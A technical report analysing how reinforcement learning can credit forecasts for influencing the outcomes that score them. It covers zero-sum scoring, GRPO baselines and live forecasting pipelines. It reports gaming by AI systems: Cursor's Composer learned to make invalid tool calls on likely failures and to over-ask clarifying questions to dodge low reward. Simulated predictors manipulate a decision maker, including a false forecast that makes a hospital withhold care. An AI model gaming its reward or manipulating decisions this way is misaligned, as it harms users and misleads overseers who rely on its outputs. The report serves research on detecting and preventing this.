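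*Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) examines a training scheme for models that assign a probability to each possible answer. The scheme draws one answer at random. The reward is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not, minus the probability the model gave that answer. The paper shows that, when the correct answer is known, the expected update is exactly half the negative gradient of the Brier score.

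Suppose a concert sold out and the model had given that result a probability of 0.25. A quarter of the time, the scheme draws "sold out", with a reward of 0.75 and a log-derivative of 4. The rest of the time, it draws "seats left", with a reward of −0.75 and a log-derivative of −4/3. Each case contributes 0.75 to the average, for a total push of 1.5 upwards, which is exactly what the site's supervised update gave in the first example. (The paper's Brier score adds up the errors on both answers, so half of its gradient equals the whole gradient of the one-answer version used here.)

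Antunes and colleagues train directly on the scoring rule when they know the label, because sampling would only add noise. They consider reinforcement learning the right tool when the developer sees only the result of the action taken. In their running example, a public legal office routes court communications to its units. Sending a document to one unit reveals whether that unit was the right one, but if it was wrong, the office doesn't learn which unit was right.

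If the document itself determines which unit is right, the reward still measures accuracy. But if the units handle whatever arrives, and the office counts a routing as right unless someone sends the document back, then sending a document to a unit helps make that unit the right one. The same formula rewards the routing for that effect.

Treutlein and Hudson describe a way to remove the credit for a forecast's own effect while still sampling. *Decoupled approval*, which Uesato and colleagues published in 2020, samples the action the system takes independently of the action it asks for feedback on. The ticket site could draw two forecasts for each concert, publish one, and update the model on the other. Fans react to the published forecast, so the forecast used for the update has no effect on the outcome. The expected update then contains only the accuracy term, and the mean settles at 0.25.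 Treutlein and Hudson note that the method is unnecessary when the software can differentiate the score, but it could help when the score is discrete.

### What the influence term requires

A reinforcement-learning update can credit a forecast with its own effect only if the model's outputs vary, the particular output it samples affects the outcome, and the training system stores that output with its eventual reward.

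If every similar concert gets a forecast of exactly 0.25, the site has no data on what reward would have followed 0.24, so the update has nothing to compare. A little variation is enough to produce the term. The expected push at a mean of 0.25 is −0.1 whatever the width of the bell curve, although a narrower curve makes the estimate noisier.

How the outcome reacts to each forecast matters as much as how the forecasts vary. If the site draws ten forecasts for each concert, publishes their average, and scores each of the ten against the outcome, each draw moves the published number only a tenth as much as it would alone. Its influence slope falls from 0.2 to 0.02, and the mean settles at 0.244. If fans instead ignore the individual listing and respond to the site's average forecast over the season, one draw has no noticeable effect on its own concert, and the mean settles at 0.25. If half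 the response is to the individual forecast and half to the season's average, the mean settles at 0.214.

The derivation assumes that changing θ does not change R(x). When people respond to the model's general behaviour, R(x) does change with θ, and the standard update omits that part of the gradient. *Performative Policy Gradient* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of the policy-gradient theorem for the case where deploying a policy (the rule by which a system chooses its outputs) changes the environment's dynamics. The paper presents its algorithm as the first policy gradient designed to account for that change.

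Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, prove a constant gap between the stable policies that earlier work aimed for and the optimal one. Their method estimates the missing gradient by comparing the results of slightly different policies, and their guarantee requires a penalty on the policy strong enough to dominate the environment's shift. Ordinary reinforcement learning can therefore reward an individual forecast for influencing its concert, but it does not account for what the site gains by building a reputation for low forecasts.

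The last requirement is record-keeping. To make the update, the site needs to know which forecast it published and the probability the model gave it, and to match both with the result months later. If the site stores only the concert and the result, it can train on newly sampled forecasts, as in the archive example, but it can't credit the forecast that fans saw.

### The words around the number get the same credit

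A language model might write a few sentences of explanation before its forecast. It generates text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the log-probability is a sum with one term per token. The update multiplies this whole sum by a single reward, so a good reward makes both the wording of the explanation and the forecast number more likely.

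The wording that accompanies a forecast could matter more than the number. Suppose the site always forecasts a 0.25 chance of a sell-out but sometimes adds "seats are usually available on the night" and sometimes "similar shows sold out early". Suppose also that the first sentence lowers the chance of a sell-out by four percentage points and the second raises it by four.

| Sentence | True probability | Expected Brier score |
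|---|---|---|
| "seats are usually available on the night" | 0.21 | 0.1675 |
| none | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| "similar shows sold out early" | 0.29 | 0.2075 |

Reinforcement would favour the reassuring sentence, which improves the expected score by 0.02, nearly five times the gain from moving the number to one-sixth. The Brier score penalises an inaccurate number, which stops the number from drifting further. But it does not assess the sentence, so even a misleading sentence is penalised only if it makes the number wrong, and the model can then adjust the number. With the reassuring sentence in place, the best number is 0.1 and the expected score is 0.154.

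Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction*, study the general version of this gap, in which people react to one model while an institution uses another. An airline, for example, might show travellers one price through comparison sites and set the final price with a different model. They prove that an institution can achieve a lower loss this way than when people see the model it uses. The ticket site could publish a forecast of 0, which lowers the true chance to 20%, and privately record a forecast of 0.2. Its expected score would be 0.16, better than any forecast could get if the site had to publish the number it was scored on. The institution in their setting chooses to deceive, but when a forecast comes with an explanation, the gap arises because the reward covers text that the scoring rule doesn't check.

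### Estimating the influence term deliberately

Some researchers want the update to include the influence term, because a model that ignores people's reactions can perform badly. Hamaguchi and colleagues give the example of a seller who treats today's sales as fixed when setting prices. Every price rise then looks profitable, because the calculation leaves out the customers who would stop buying.

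*How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) introduced *performative gradient descent*, which adds an estimate of the influence term to the usual gradient. The developer has to know the general form of the data's distribution, for instance that each outcome is yes or no with some probability. After a few rounds of ordinary retraining, the method compares data from past deployments to estimate how that distribution changed with the model.

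Between the ticket site's first two seasons, its forecast fell by 0.2 and the share of concerts that sold out fell from 30% to 26%. Dividing the 0.04 fall in sell-outs by the 0.2 cut in the forecast gives an influence slope of 0.2. In the third season, the site publishes a forecast of 0.26, and 25.2% of concerts sell out. The accuracy term is 0.016 and the estimated influence term is 0.096. Together they push the forecast down seven times as strongly as retraining would, because retraining uses only the accuracy term.

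Izzo and colleagues can also estimate the influence term with a REINFORCE-style method, but they apply the log-derivative trick to the probability of the data. That probability depends on how people react, so the developer has to supply its form and estimate its slope. When a forecaster samples its own forecasts, the trick applies to the model's probability of choosing each forecast, which the software already has. Reinforcement learning can therefore include the influence term without the developer intending it, whereas in performative gradient descent the developer has to add it.

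Hamaguchi and colleagues note that the guarantees for performative gradient descent mainly cover one-dimensional bell-curve data with fixed variance. The guarantees also require successive models to keep differing, because the slope estimate divides by the change between deployments. Their own method creates these differences deliberately by deploying, at every step, versions of the model with each parameter moved slightly up and slightly down, then comparing the resulting data. The ticket site might publish 0.24 for some concerts and 0.26 for comparable ones. If 24.8% of the first group and 25.2% of the second sold out, the slope would again be 0.2. This is practical for one parameter, but a model with a thousand would need two thousand variants at every step. The paper also offers a version that needs less data.

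*Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* (Cyffers, Atif and colleagues, 2024) uses *reparameterisation*, which describes each data point as an unaffected value plus a shift that the model causes, and differentiates through the shift. The developer needs to know how the shift depends on the model, but not the distribution itself. In the paper's example with bell-curve data, the variance of the estimate does not depend on the number of dimensions. The variance of the score-function estimate that Izzo and colleagues use grows with the number of dimensions, even with the best baseline.

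Reparameterisation works better for quantities that can shift smoothly, like the watch time in Hardt's model, than for yes-or-no events. An influence term need not reward distortion. Suppose the average watch time is s + βm when the prediction is m, and the random variation around that average is constant. Under squared error, the influence term is then −β times the accuracy term. Both are zero at the same prediction, s/(1 − β), so the score-optimal prediction is the fixed point. If watch times varied more for heavily promoted videos, the influence term would reward distortion, as it does when predicting sell-outs.

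| Method | What the developer must know | What has to vary |
|---|---|---|
| Score-function update on sampled forecasts | The model's own probability for each forecast | The forecast for each event |
| Performative gradient descent | The form of the data's distribution | The deployed model, from one round to the next |
| Finite differences between deployed models | The form of the data's distribution | Each parameter, up and down, at every step |
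| Reparameterised gradient | How the model shifts each data point | Nothing more, once the shift is known |

### Making two predictors compete

A score-optimal forecast can be very harmful. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is over 70%. For one type of patient, the chance is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. As in the Covid-19 example, every possible forecast is wrong, so ordinary gradient training never settles. The score-optimal forecast is 70%, which denies these patients the extra care, so 90% of them die.

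Suppose a forecaster is trained on forecasts it samples. A forecast of 72% triggers the extra care and has an expected Brier score of about 0.43, while a forecast of 68% does not trigger it and has an expected score of about 0.14. Lower Brier scores are better, so the update makes the 68% forecast more likely.

The hospital could instead ask for a conditional forecast for each treatment. An honest predictor would report 20% with extra care and 90% without. The hospital would then give the extra care, and the predictor's expected score would be 0.16. But a predictor that falsely reports more than 90% with extra care leads the hospital to withhold it, and its accurate 90% forecast then gets a better expected score of 0.09. Nobody tests the false forecast, because the hospital didn't choose that treatment.

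Hudson proposes scoring at least two predictors together. Each receives its own score minus the average score of the others, so the rewards always sum to zero. If a predictor makes the outcome easier to forecast, the others benefit equally, so it gains nothing. Hudson proves that with this score and a suitable decision rule, honest reporting is an equilibrium, and the decision maker chooses the option it truly prefers in every equilibrium. In the hospital example, the hospital would act on the most favourable prediction for each treatment. A second predictor could then report 20% for extra care, get the hospital to provide it, and beat the dishonest one. Hudson also proves that, among scoring rules that don't depend on which outcomes are good or bad, only zero-sum rules of this form can work for every possible preference.

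The same subtraction would work for the ticket site. If two forecasters each predict every concert and the site publishes the average, the unpredictable part of the Brier score is the same for both and cancels. A forecaster's influence on the concert then matters only when the two disagree, and on average the update contains only the accuracy term. Both forecasters settle at 0.25. The cancellation requires both forecasters to face the same outcome.

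Hudson tested the idea in a small simulation. A randomly initialised neural network set the true probabilities of eight outcomes for each of eight actions, given eight variables describing the situation. A simulated decision maker with random preferences tended to choose the actions that looked best according to the predictions. Hudson trained models to predict the outcomes and ran the gradient through the decision maker's choice, so that each update included the prediction's effect on that choice.

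Models trained this way without any countermeasure became the most accurate about the actions that the decision maker chose. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. Hudson explains that the problem compounds because the worse a model's prediction for an action, the more the gradient pushes it to keep the decision maker from choosing that action. The update also works against corrections that would make the choice more likely.

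Hudson tried two versions of the zero-sum score. One scored the model against a frozen copy that made identical predictions. The other used *dropout*, which randomly disables parts of a network, to get two different predictions from the same model. With both versions, accuracy rose for the chosen actions and for all eight actions together, and the decision maker's results kept improving.

Another experiment started with models that had already learned to manipulate the choice. Competing with an identical copy reduced the manipulation about as well as removing the gradient through the decision maker's choice, which Hudson expected because the two produce nearly identical updates. The dropout version reduced it faster and further. Hudson suggests that when two predictions differ slightly, the more accurate one gains if the decision maker picks the action they disagree about, which would reward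 the model for correcting predictions it had neglected. The results held when Hudson changed the scoring rule, the decision rule or the number of predictors, and when the models had first trained on historical data.

Hudson's simulation shows how damaging an influence term in the update can be, and that zero-sum scoring can remove it. Hudson introduced the term by differentiating through a decision rule that the software could compute, so the simulation doesn't show that outcome training produces it.

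## Do today's outcome-trained systems meet the conditions for that credit?

A reinforcement-learning update can credit a forecast for its own effect on the outcome if the model varies its forecasts, people act on the particular forecast it sampled, and the system stores that forecast until its reward arrives. Language models trained to forecast already meet the first condition, because developers usually sample several answers to each question. Whether these systems meet the other two depends on when the outcome is fixed and who sees the forecast before then.

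| Training pipeline | Can a sampled forecast move the outcome that scores it? | What the update contains |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers questions that have already resolved | No | Accuracy term |
| The model answers open questions and nobody sees the forecasts | No | Accuracy term |
| A site publishes forecasts, then trains on new forecasts for the same questions after they resolve | No, but an earlier forecast may have moved it | Accuracy term, with influenced labels |
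| A site publishes forecasts, stores them and rewards them after the questions resolve | Yes | Accuracy term, plus an influence term unless the baseline cancels it |

### Training on the past

Researchers mostly train forecasters on events that have already happened. A language model's training data ends at some date, so the model can't have memorized the outcomes of later events. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used this cutoff to build a training set, OpenForesight, from 248,321 news articles published between June 2023 and April 2025. One language model wrote up to three questions per article, with answers taken from the text, and another removed unclear questions and rewrote those that gave the answer away. Of about 745,000 candidate questions, 52,183 remained.

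They then trained models from the Qwen3 family, mainly one with 8 billion parameters, to give an answer and a probability. The model could read only news published at least a month before each question's resolution date. The reward combined correctness with a version of the Brier score, because rewarding only correctness hurt calibration and rewarding only the score discouraged guesses on hard questions. On events from May to August 2025, the trained model matched much larger commercial models.

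Chandak and colleagues say they use past events because waiting for new ones to resolve is too slow. A side effect is that the influence slope is exactly zero, as it was for the ticket site's archive.

That remains true when the model forecasts the same event repeatedly. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replays 1,338 training events from the prediction market Polymarket, together with an archive of dated news. An agent (a model that can search and run code) forecasts each event at several past dates and sees only the news available by each date. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the model GLM-4.5-Air in this environment and lowered its Brier score on later events from 0.731 to 0.626. (These scores add up the errors over all possible answers, so they are higher than the yes-or-no scores used elsewhere in this report.) Because the news is already recorded,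 a forecast made for March can't change the news that the agent reads for April, as it could in a live setting.

### FutureWorld trains on questions that are still open

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the loop in which a model forecasts a live event and later learns from the result. It collects events from 72 websites and turns them into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas on a given day will fall between 84 and 85°F. This produces an average of about 2,047 questions a day, of which it keeps 500 after balancing the topics and removing near-duplicates.

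At 20:00 each day, the model receives questions that should resolve the next day. It must search the web at least once before giving a probability. The system samples four separate attempts at each question and stores them in full, including the searches and the final forecast. At 20:30 the following day, it looks up the outcomes, fills in the rewards and updates the model. The reward is the negative Brier score, and an attempt without a valid probability gets −1, the worst possible score.

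Over five days, about 36% of questions had no retrievable answer at the scheduled hour, sometimes because the source published late or organisers had postponed or cancelled the event. The system drops those questions. By this report's arithmetic, that leaves roughly 320 questions and 1,290 scored attempts a day, or about 10,000 attempts over the whole experiment.

Han and colleagues trained three small open models for eight days: Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-3B and an 8-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1. They saved each model daily, then tested all nine versions, including the untrained one, on the same day with the same 500 questions. Accuracy and Brier scores generally improved over the eight days, and calibration error fell. The paper plots these gains but doesn't tabulate them. The improvement also carried over to a daily benchmark with multiple-choice and numerical questions. On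 some days a trained model beat GPT-5.4 with web search, though that benchmark has at most 50 questions a day.

Han and colleagues describe no step in FutureWorld at which anyone acts on a forecast. The forecasts stay in storage until the outcomes arrive, and the agent's searches only bring information in. FutureWorld varies its forecasts and keeps the records that an influence term needs, but it has no readers to influence. Its results show that rewards arriving a day late can improve a forecaster, but they aren't evidence about whether training rewards influence.

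It would be easy to show the forecasts to people, and doing so would affect the outcomes of some questions. One benchmark question asks which words Google's executives will use on an earnings call, and an executive who read the forecast could avoid the predicted words. Publishing a forecast of tomorrow's temperature in Dallas, however, wouldn't change the temperature.

Other live pipelines avoid the problem by not using the outcome. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, scored forecasts on Polymarket's 512 busiest yes-or-no questions against the current market price, as an estimate of the true probability. The reward is available immediately, and a forecast could affect it only by moving the market price before the system recorded that price. Han and colleagues describe a system from the company UniPat AI that works on live questions but uses a rubric to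 reward the quality of the forecasting process.

### When published forecasts enter tomorrow's archive

Chandak and colleagues designed their method for repeated use, since a fixed set of past questions becomes less useful as newer models come out with more recent knowledge. If a company uses the method every year and also publishes its model's forecasts, next year's news will cover some events that this year's forecasts influenced, and the method will turn those events into training questions.

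That company would be in the same position as the ticket site when it trains on its archive. The old forecasts would have influenced the labels, but no newly sampled answer would get credit for that influence.

None of the forecasting systems described above publishes its forecasts and is then trained with rewards on those same outputs. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists self-fulfilling predictions among the challenges that better forecasters would create. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) leaves methods for handling feedback between deployed forecasts and their outcomes to future work.

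### Forecasts that share an outcome can cancel the credit

If a developer built such a system, the usual training algorithm, *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), would remove much of the credit. OpenForesight, AlphaBet and FutureWorld all use GRPO, which samples a group of answers to one question and scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from its own. In FutureWorld, the group is the four attempts at a question.

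Ye and colleagues prove in the AlphaBet paper that, for a group of G forecasts scored with a proper scoring rule, subtracting this average only multiplies the expected update by 1 − 1/G. But their proof assumes that the forecasts are independent of the outcome, which is no longer true once people can read one of the forecasts before the event.

The derivation and numbers below are this report's own. Suppose the ticket site draws K independent forecasts for a concert from a bell curve with mean μ, publishes one at random, and scores all K against the concert's single result. The outcome response is again f(p) = 0.2 + 0.2p.

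Since the result y is either 0 or 1, y² equals y, and the reward for a forecast x is

−(x − y)² = −x² + 2xy − y.

The last term, −y, is the same for every forecast in the group. It is also the reason a single forecast gains by making a sell-out less likely, because a sell-out costs a low forecast a lot. Subtracting the group's average reward removes it and leaves

−(x² − average of the squared forecasts) + 2y(x − average forecast).

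If the concert sells out, the forecast now gains or loses only according to whether it is above or below the group's average. The published forecast is above the average as often as below, so with a straight-line response its effect on the concert earns it nothing on average. The expected update per forecast is

(1 − 1/K) · 2(f(μ) − μ),

which is the accuracy term, slightly shrunk. The mean forecast settles at 0.25, the fixed point.

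The two forecasts from the previous section illustrate the cancellation. Suppose the site draws 0.20 and 0.30 from a bell curve with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.05. If seats remain, 0.20 scores better by 0.05, and the combined push on the mean is −1. If the concert sells out, 0.30 scores better by 0.15, and the push is +3. Publishing 0.20 makes a sell-out 24% likely, for an average push of −0.04, while publishing 0.30 makes it 26% likely, for an average push of +0.04. The site publishes each forecast half the time, so the two pushes cancel. When the site rewarded only the forecast it had published, the push was −0.1 whichever one it published.

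Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, prove a general result that explains this. When one answer affects the rewards of the others in its group, GRPO gives a weight of 1 to its effect on its own reward and −1/(K − 1) to its effect on each of the other K − 1 rewards. If the published forecast makes the concert easier to predict, every forecast in the group benefits by about the same amount, and because the weights add up to zero, these benefits nearly cancel. Gao and colleagues note that GRPO can't detect a reward shared by the whole group.

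The theorem was checked by enumerating every possible group of answers in small problems and then by training a 9-billion-parameter model. In all 12 runs for which the theory gives an exact prediction, the model ended up where predicted. Those runs rewarded varied answers, so they test the weights but not how published forecasts behave.

The same cancellation applies to the text accompanying a forecast. If the site samples four answers, all with a forecast of 0.25, and publishes the one with the reassuring sentence from the previous section, the emptier hall improves all four scores equally. The sentence gets no credit unless the model also tends to pair it with different numbers.

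GRPO therefore unintentionally does roughly what Hudson's competing predictors were designed to do, since in both cases the rewards within a group sum to zero. Gao and colleagues consider this a defect, because many developers want answers to get credit for helping the group. They propose a variant, Team-GRPO, that counts each answer's effect on the others with a weight of +1. Using Team-GRPO on a published forecast would put the influence term back.

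### Where the cancellation fails

The cancellation depends on the shape of the outcome response and on how the developer computes the baseline. The table shows where the ticket site's mean forecast ends up. In every row but the last, the site draws four forecasts for each concert and publishes one. In the last row, it draws only one. These are also this report's calculations, and they use a standard deviation of 0.05 for the forecasts.

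| How the site judges a forecast | Where the mean forecast goes |
|---|---|
| Against the average for the same concert | 0.25 |
| Against the same average, with a curved outcome response | 0.252 |
| Against the same average, divided by the group's standard deviation | Falls towards 0 |
| Against the average for other concerts | 0.233 |
| Against the average for other concerts, with one forecast per concert | 0.167 |

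If the response is curved, so that the influence slope changes with the forecast at a rate f″, some of the influence term remains. For forecasts with standard deviation σ, the remaining push is 2σ²f″/K, before applying the same factor of 1 − 1/K that shrinks the accuracy term. In the curved example, the slope is still 0.2 at a forecast of 0.25 but rises to 0.45 at a forecast of 0.5. The remaining push is then 0.00125, compared with 0.1 for a single rewarded forecast.

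A sudden jump in the response leaves more of the influence term in the update. In Hudson's intensive care unit, a forecast risk of death above 70% triggers extra care, which cuts the patient's chance of dying from 90% to 20%. Suppose the forecasts have a mean of 65% and a standard deviation of five percentage points. An update that rewards a single published forecast pushes the mean down, away from the threshold for extra care, with a strength of about 1.08. With groups of four, the update pushes the mean up with a strength of about 0.14, because the accuracy term now outweighs what remains of the influence term.

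Dividing by the group's standard deviation, which is part of the standard GRPO formula Levy gives, causes a bigger problem. In a group of two, it reduces the rewards to +1 for the closer forecast and −1 for the other. Three concerts in four leave seats unsold, so the lower forecast usually gets the +1, however large its error, and the mean forecast keeps falling.

In the AlphaBet paper, Ye and colleagues derive the probability that the divided update pushes forecasts toward when groups are large. They divide the true probability of each outcome by how much the rewards vary when that outcome occurs, then rescale the results to sum to 1. With forecasts near 0.25, rewards vary three times as much when the concert sells out as when it doesn't, so the update pushes forecasts toward 0.1. As the forecasts fall, this target falls too.

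This drift happens even if nobody reads the forecasts. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) traces overconfident forecasts of random events to the same division, and finds that the update is approximately unbiased without it. Chandak and colleagues trained without the division, as did Ye and colleagues for AlphaBet. But if fans read the forecasts, the drift towards 0 also reduces sell-outs from 25% to 20%, which makes concerts more predictable. Someone who saw only the forecasts and the results might conclude that training had rewarded the model for reducing sell-outs.

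A baseline taken from other concerts restores credit for influence. It doesn't depend on this concert's result, so the published forecast keeps the full benefit of having changed that result. If the site trains on all four forecasts, the other three contribute only accuracy terms, which dilutes the influence term to a quarter of its size. With one forecast per concert, there is no dilution, and the mean settles at one-sixth, the score-optimal forecast. A developer who deploys a forecaster and trains it on its published forecasts would naturally end up in the one-forecast case, because a live service usually gives one answer to each question.

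Measuring a separate outcome for each forecast also restores the credit. If the site shows four different forecasts to four separate groups of fans and counts each group's purchases separately, each forecast affects only its own group's purchases, so the four rewards no longer share an effect that subtracting their average could remove.

### A product that does change its own reward

With coding assistants, each user sees one response and reacts to it, and that reaction becomes the reward. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding model, Composer, partly on reactions from real users, according to the company's own account (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*). Composer is an assistant, so nobody scores it on forecast accuracy.

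Cursor deploys a version of Composer, collects billions of tokens of user interactions, converts the users' responses into rewards, and updates the model. Engineers then run the new version through a set of tests, including Cursor's own benchmark, and release it if it hasn't become noticeably worse. The cycle takes about five hours. Cursor keeps it short so that the model being trained is nearly the same as the one that produced the data.

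Composer meets all three conditions. Its responses vary, users act on the one they receive, and Cursor links their reactions back to it. The developers want this influence because an assistant should change what happens to the user's code. They wanted to train with real users because users are much harder to simulate than computers.

In an A/B test, which shows different versions to different users, Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's code, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses arrived 10.3% faster. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error. Fewer complaints could mean better code, or could come from other behaviour that gives users less to complain about.

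Cursor found two cases of the second kind. Composer often has to call a tool, for instance to read a file. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so these responses never earned a negative reward. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting such calls as failures.

In the other example, Composer began to ask users clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, and a response with no edit couldn't lose points for bad code. Some clarifying questions are useful, but the reward never penalized asking too many. Jackson and colleagues report that without a correction, the share of responses with edits falls steeply. They noticed the change while monitoring the system and adjusted the reward.

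In both cases the model was rewarded because its outputs changed the feedback, and no one had intended to reward that behaviour. The evidence is unusually direct because the company could see both the behaviour and the flaw in the reward that produced it. But an assistant has far more ways to affect its reward than a forecaster that publishes a number, and Composer's feedback arrives within about an hour.

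Cursor Tab, another feature of Cursor's editor, is closer to forecasting. It predicts a programmer's next edit and offers to make it. According to ZenML's *Online Reinforcement Learning for Code Completion at Scale* (2025), a summary of Cursor's work by another software company, a simplified version of the reward is 0.75 if the programmer accepts the suggestion, −0.25 if not, and 0 if the model shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is p − 0.25, so showing nothing is better when p is below 25%. Cursor trains the model on this reward with a score-function update.

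Suggesting an edit makes the edit easier to make, so the suggestion changes the behaviour it predicts. Suppose programmers accept one suggestion 30% of the time and another 40%. The expected rewards are 0.05 and 0.15, so the second suggestion gets three times the reward whether its code is better or just easier to accept without checking. ZenML's summary reports a 21% drop in suggestions and a 28% rise in the acceptance rate after training, and notes that showing fewer suggestions would raise the rate even if their quality stayed the same.

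The broken tool calls suggest that anyone who wants to train on published forecasts should check whether a forecast can affect which questions get scored. FutureWorld gives invalid answers the worst reward, so a malformed forecast is still penalised. But it drops questions about cancelled events, and a published forecast might cause a cancellation. If a low forecast leads a promoter to cancel a concert, that forecast is never scored. When four forecasts are about the same concert, all four are dropped and none gains on the others. With one forecast per concert, those that would have scored badly could be dropped more often than the rest, which would favour forecasts that get events cancelled.

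## Is the push large enough to matter when each forecast barely moves its outcome?

When a service publishes one forecast per event and trains on that forecast's score, the score reflects the forecast's whole effect on the outcome. The effect is strong at the ticket site, where a ten-point change in the forecast moves the true chance of a sell-out by two points. Most published forecasts probably move their events far less, and a single yes-or-no result is mostly luck. A tiny effect might add up over many updates, or random variation might outweigh it.

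In this section the site again draws one forecast per concert from a bell curve with mean 0.25 and standard deviation s = 0.05, and its baseline is the average reward for that kind of concert. To compare strong and weak influence, let the outcome response be

f(p) = 0.25 + b(p − 0.25),

so that the fixed point stays at 0.25 whatever the influence slope b. With b = 0.2 this is the familiar 0.2 + 0.2p. Unless a sentence credits a number to a source, it is this report's own calculation from these assumptions.

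### The signal in a single outcome

Each concert pushes the mean forecast by the reward's distance from its average, multiplied by (x − μ)/s², where x is the forecast the site drew and μ is the mean. Near the fixed point, the reward is about −f² if seats remain and −(1 − f)² if the concert sells out, a gap of 1 − 2f. A yes-or-no outcome has a standard deviation of √(f(1 − f)), and the multiplier has a standard deviation of 1/s. The noise in one push is therefore about

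(1 − 2f) · √(f(1 − f)) / s,

which is 4.3 for the ticket site. The signal is the influence term, b(1 − 2f), which is 0.1. Dividing the signal by the noise cancels 1 − 2f and leaves

signal-to-noise ratio = b · s / √(f(1 − f)).

The numerator of this fraction is how far a typical random draw moves the event's true chance, and the denominator is how far luck moves the result. At the ticket site, these are 1 and 43 percentage points, respectively.

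Averaging over N outcomes shrinks the noise by √N, so the signal reaches two standard errors, a common threshold for telling an effect from chance, when

N = 4f(1 − f) / (b²s²).

The last column below shows how long that would take at roughly 320 outcomes a day, the rate at which FutureWorld scored questions. FutureWorld showed its forecasts to nobody, so it is only an example of a realistic pace.

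| Influence slope b | Signal-to-noise ratio per outcome | Outcomes for two standard errors | Time at 320 outcomes a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.023 | 7,500 | 23 days |
| 0.05 | 0.0058 | 120,000 | 1 year |
| 0.01 | 0.0012 | 3 million | 26 years |
| 0.001 | 0.00012 | 300 million | 2,600 years |

Detecting a slope ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many outcomes. Rare events are harder still, because forecasts near zero can vary only a little. For an event with a 1% chance and a forecast spread of 0.002, proportionally the same as before, detecting a slope of 0.2 would take about 250,000 outcomes.

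A statistician who plotted results against the site's random draws and fitted a line would need the same number of concerts to show that the line slopes upwards, because the update uses no better information about the fans than the statistician has.

A developer could reduce the noise by scoring forecasts against something steadier than the result, such as a late market price, but this would also remove the incentive to influence the result. A forecaster scored on results gains by making them depend less on luck, and a price has already averaged out that luck. If the price equals the true chance f(x), the penalty is (x − f(x))², which is zero at the fixed point.

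### Drift against diffusion

Luck in a concert's result makes the updates more erratic but doesn't change their average direction. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) proves that REINFORCE stays correct on average when the rewards contain random noise with a mean of zero. Luck is noise of this kind because it averages to zero for any given forecast.

So the push from influence is consistent, however small. If the site held its mean at 0.25 and added up the pushes from N concerts, the expected total (the drift) would grow in proportion to N, while the noise in the total (the diffusion) would grow in proportion to √N. Drift always outgrows diffusion eventually, but with a slope of 0.01 this takes many concerts. The total would have the right sign about 55% of the time after 10,000 concerts and 84% of the time after 750,000.

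In real training, the mean moves away from 0.25 as the pushes add up. Once the forecast leaves the fixed point, the accuracy term pulls it back, which gradually erases the effects of both old pushes and old luck. How quickly this happens depends on the step size. Suppose the steps are large enough for the site to correct most of an error within 10,000 concerts. With a slope of 0.01, luck then makes the forecast wander by about 1.6 percentage points around its average, and influence shifts that average by about a quarter of a percentage point. For the wandering to be as small as the shift, correcting most of an error would have to take about 375,000 concerts. The site would then be very slow to adjust its forecasts when audiences changed.

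Training can combine information from different kinds of events if their outcomes push a shared parameter in the same direction. The influence term pushes a forecast of 0.25 down and one of 0.75 up, so it has a consistent effect on a parameter that controls how far forecasts lie from one half, but not on one that raises or lowers all forecasts together. If the slope is positive for most events, a large model could learn to exaggerate its forecasts slightly from millions of unrelated questions, even if no single kind of question supplied enough data. If some forecasts are self-fulfilling and others self-defeating, the pushes partly cancel.

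### Where the forecast settles

The accuracy term also limits how much the push can achieve. Setting the full derivative to zero gives the distance between the fixed point p and the place where the forecast settles:

b(1 − 2p) / (2(1 − 2b)).

The improvement in the expected Brier score, compared with publishing the fixed point, is

b²(1 − 2p)² / (4(1 − 2b)).

When influence is weak, the distortion is proportional to the slope and the gain to its square. The last column of the next table gives the number of outcomes an auditor would need to observe to show, at two standard errors, that the settled forecast differs from the event's frequency.

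| Influence slope b | Forecast settles at | Improvement in Brier score | Outcomes needed to expose the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.167 | 0.0042 | 160 |
| 0.05 | 0.236 | 0.00017 | 4,300 |
| 0.01 | 0.2474 | 0.0000064 | 120,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.24975 | 0.00000006 | 12 million |

With a slope of 0.01, decades of training would leave forecasts a quarter of a percentage point too low. An ordinary calibration check could find an error of that size using about one twenty-fifth as many outcomes as training needed to detect the influence. The check would not reveal the cause, because other faults in an update, such as dividing rewards by the group's standard deviation, can also make forecasts too low.

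Random sampling also reduces accuracy. Drawing forecasts with a spread of s worsens the expected score by (1 − 2b)s². With a spread s of 0.05 and a slope b of 0.01, this is 0.00245 per forecast, nearly 400 times the most the site could gain by using its influence. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that finding a performatively optimal model usually requires exploring how the world responds to many models. When the slope is weak, this exploration worsens the score more than reaching the optimum improves it.

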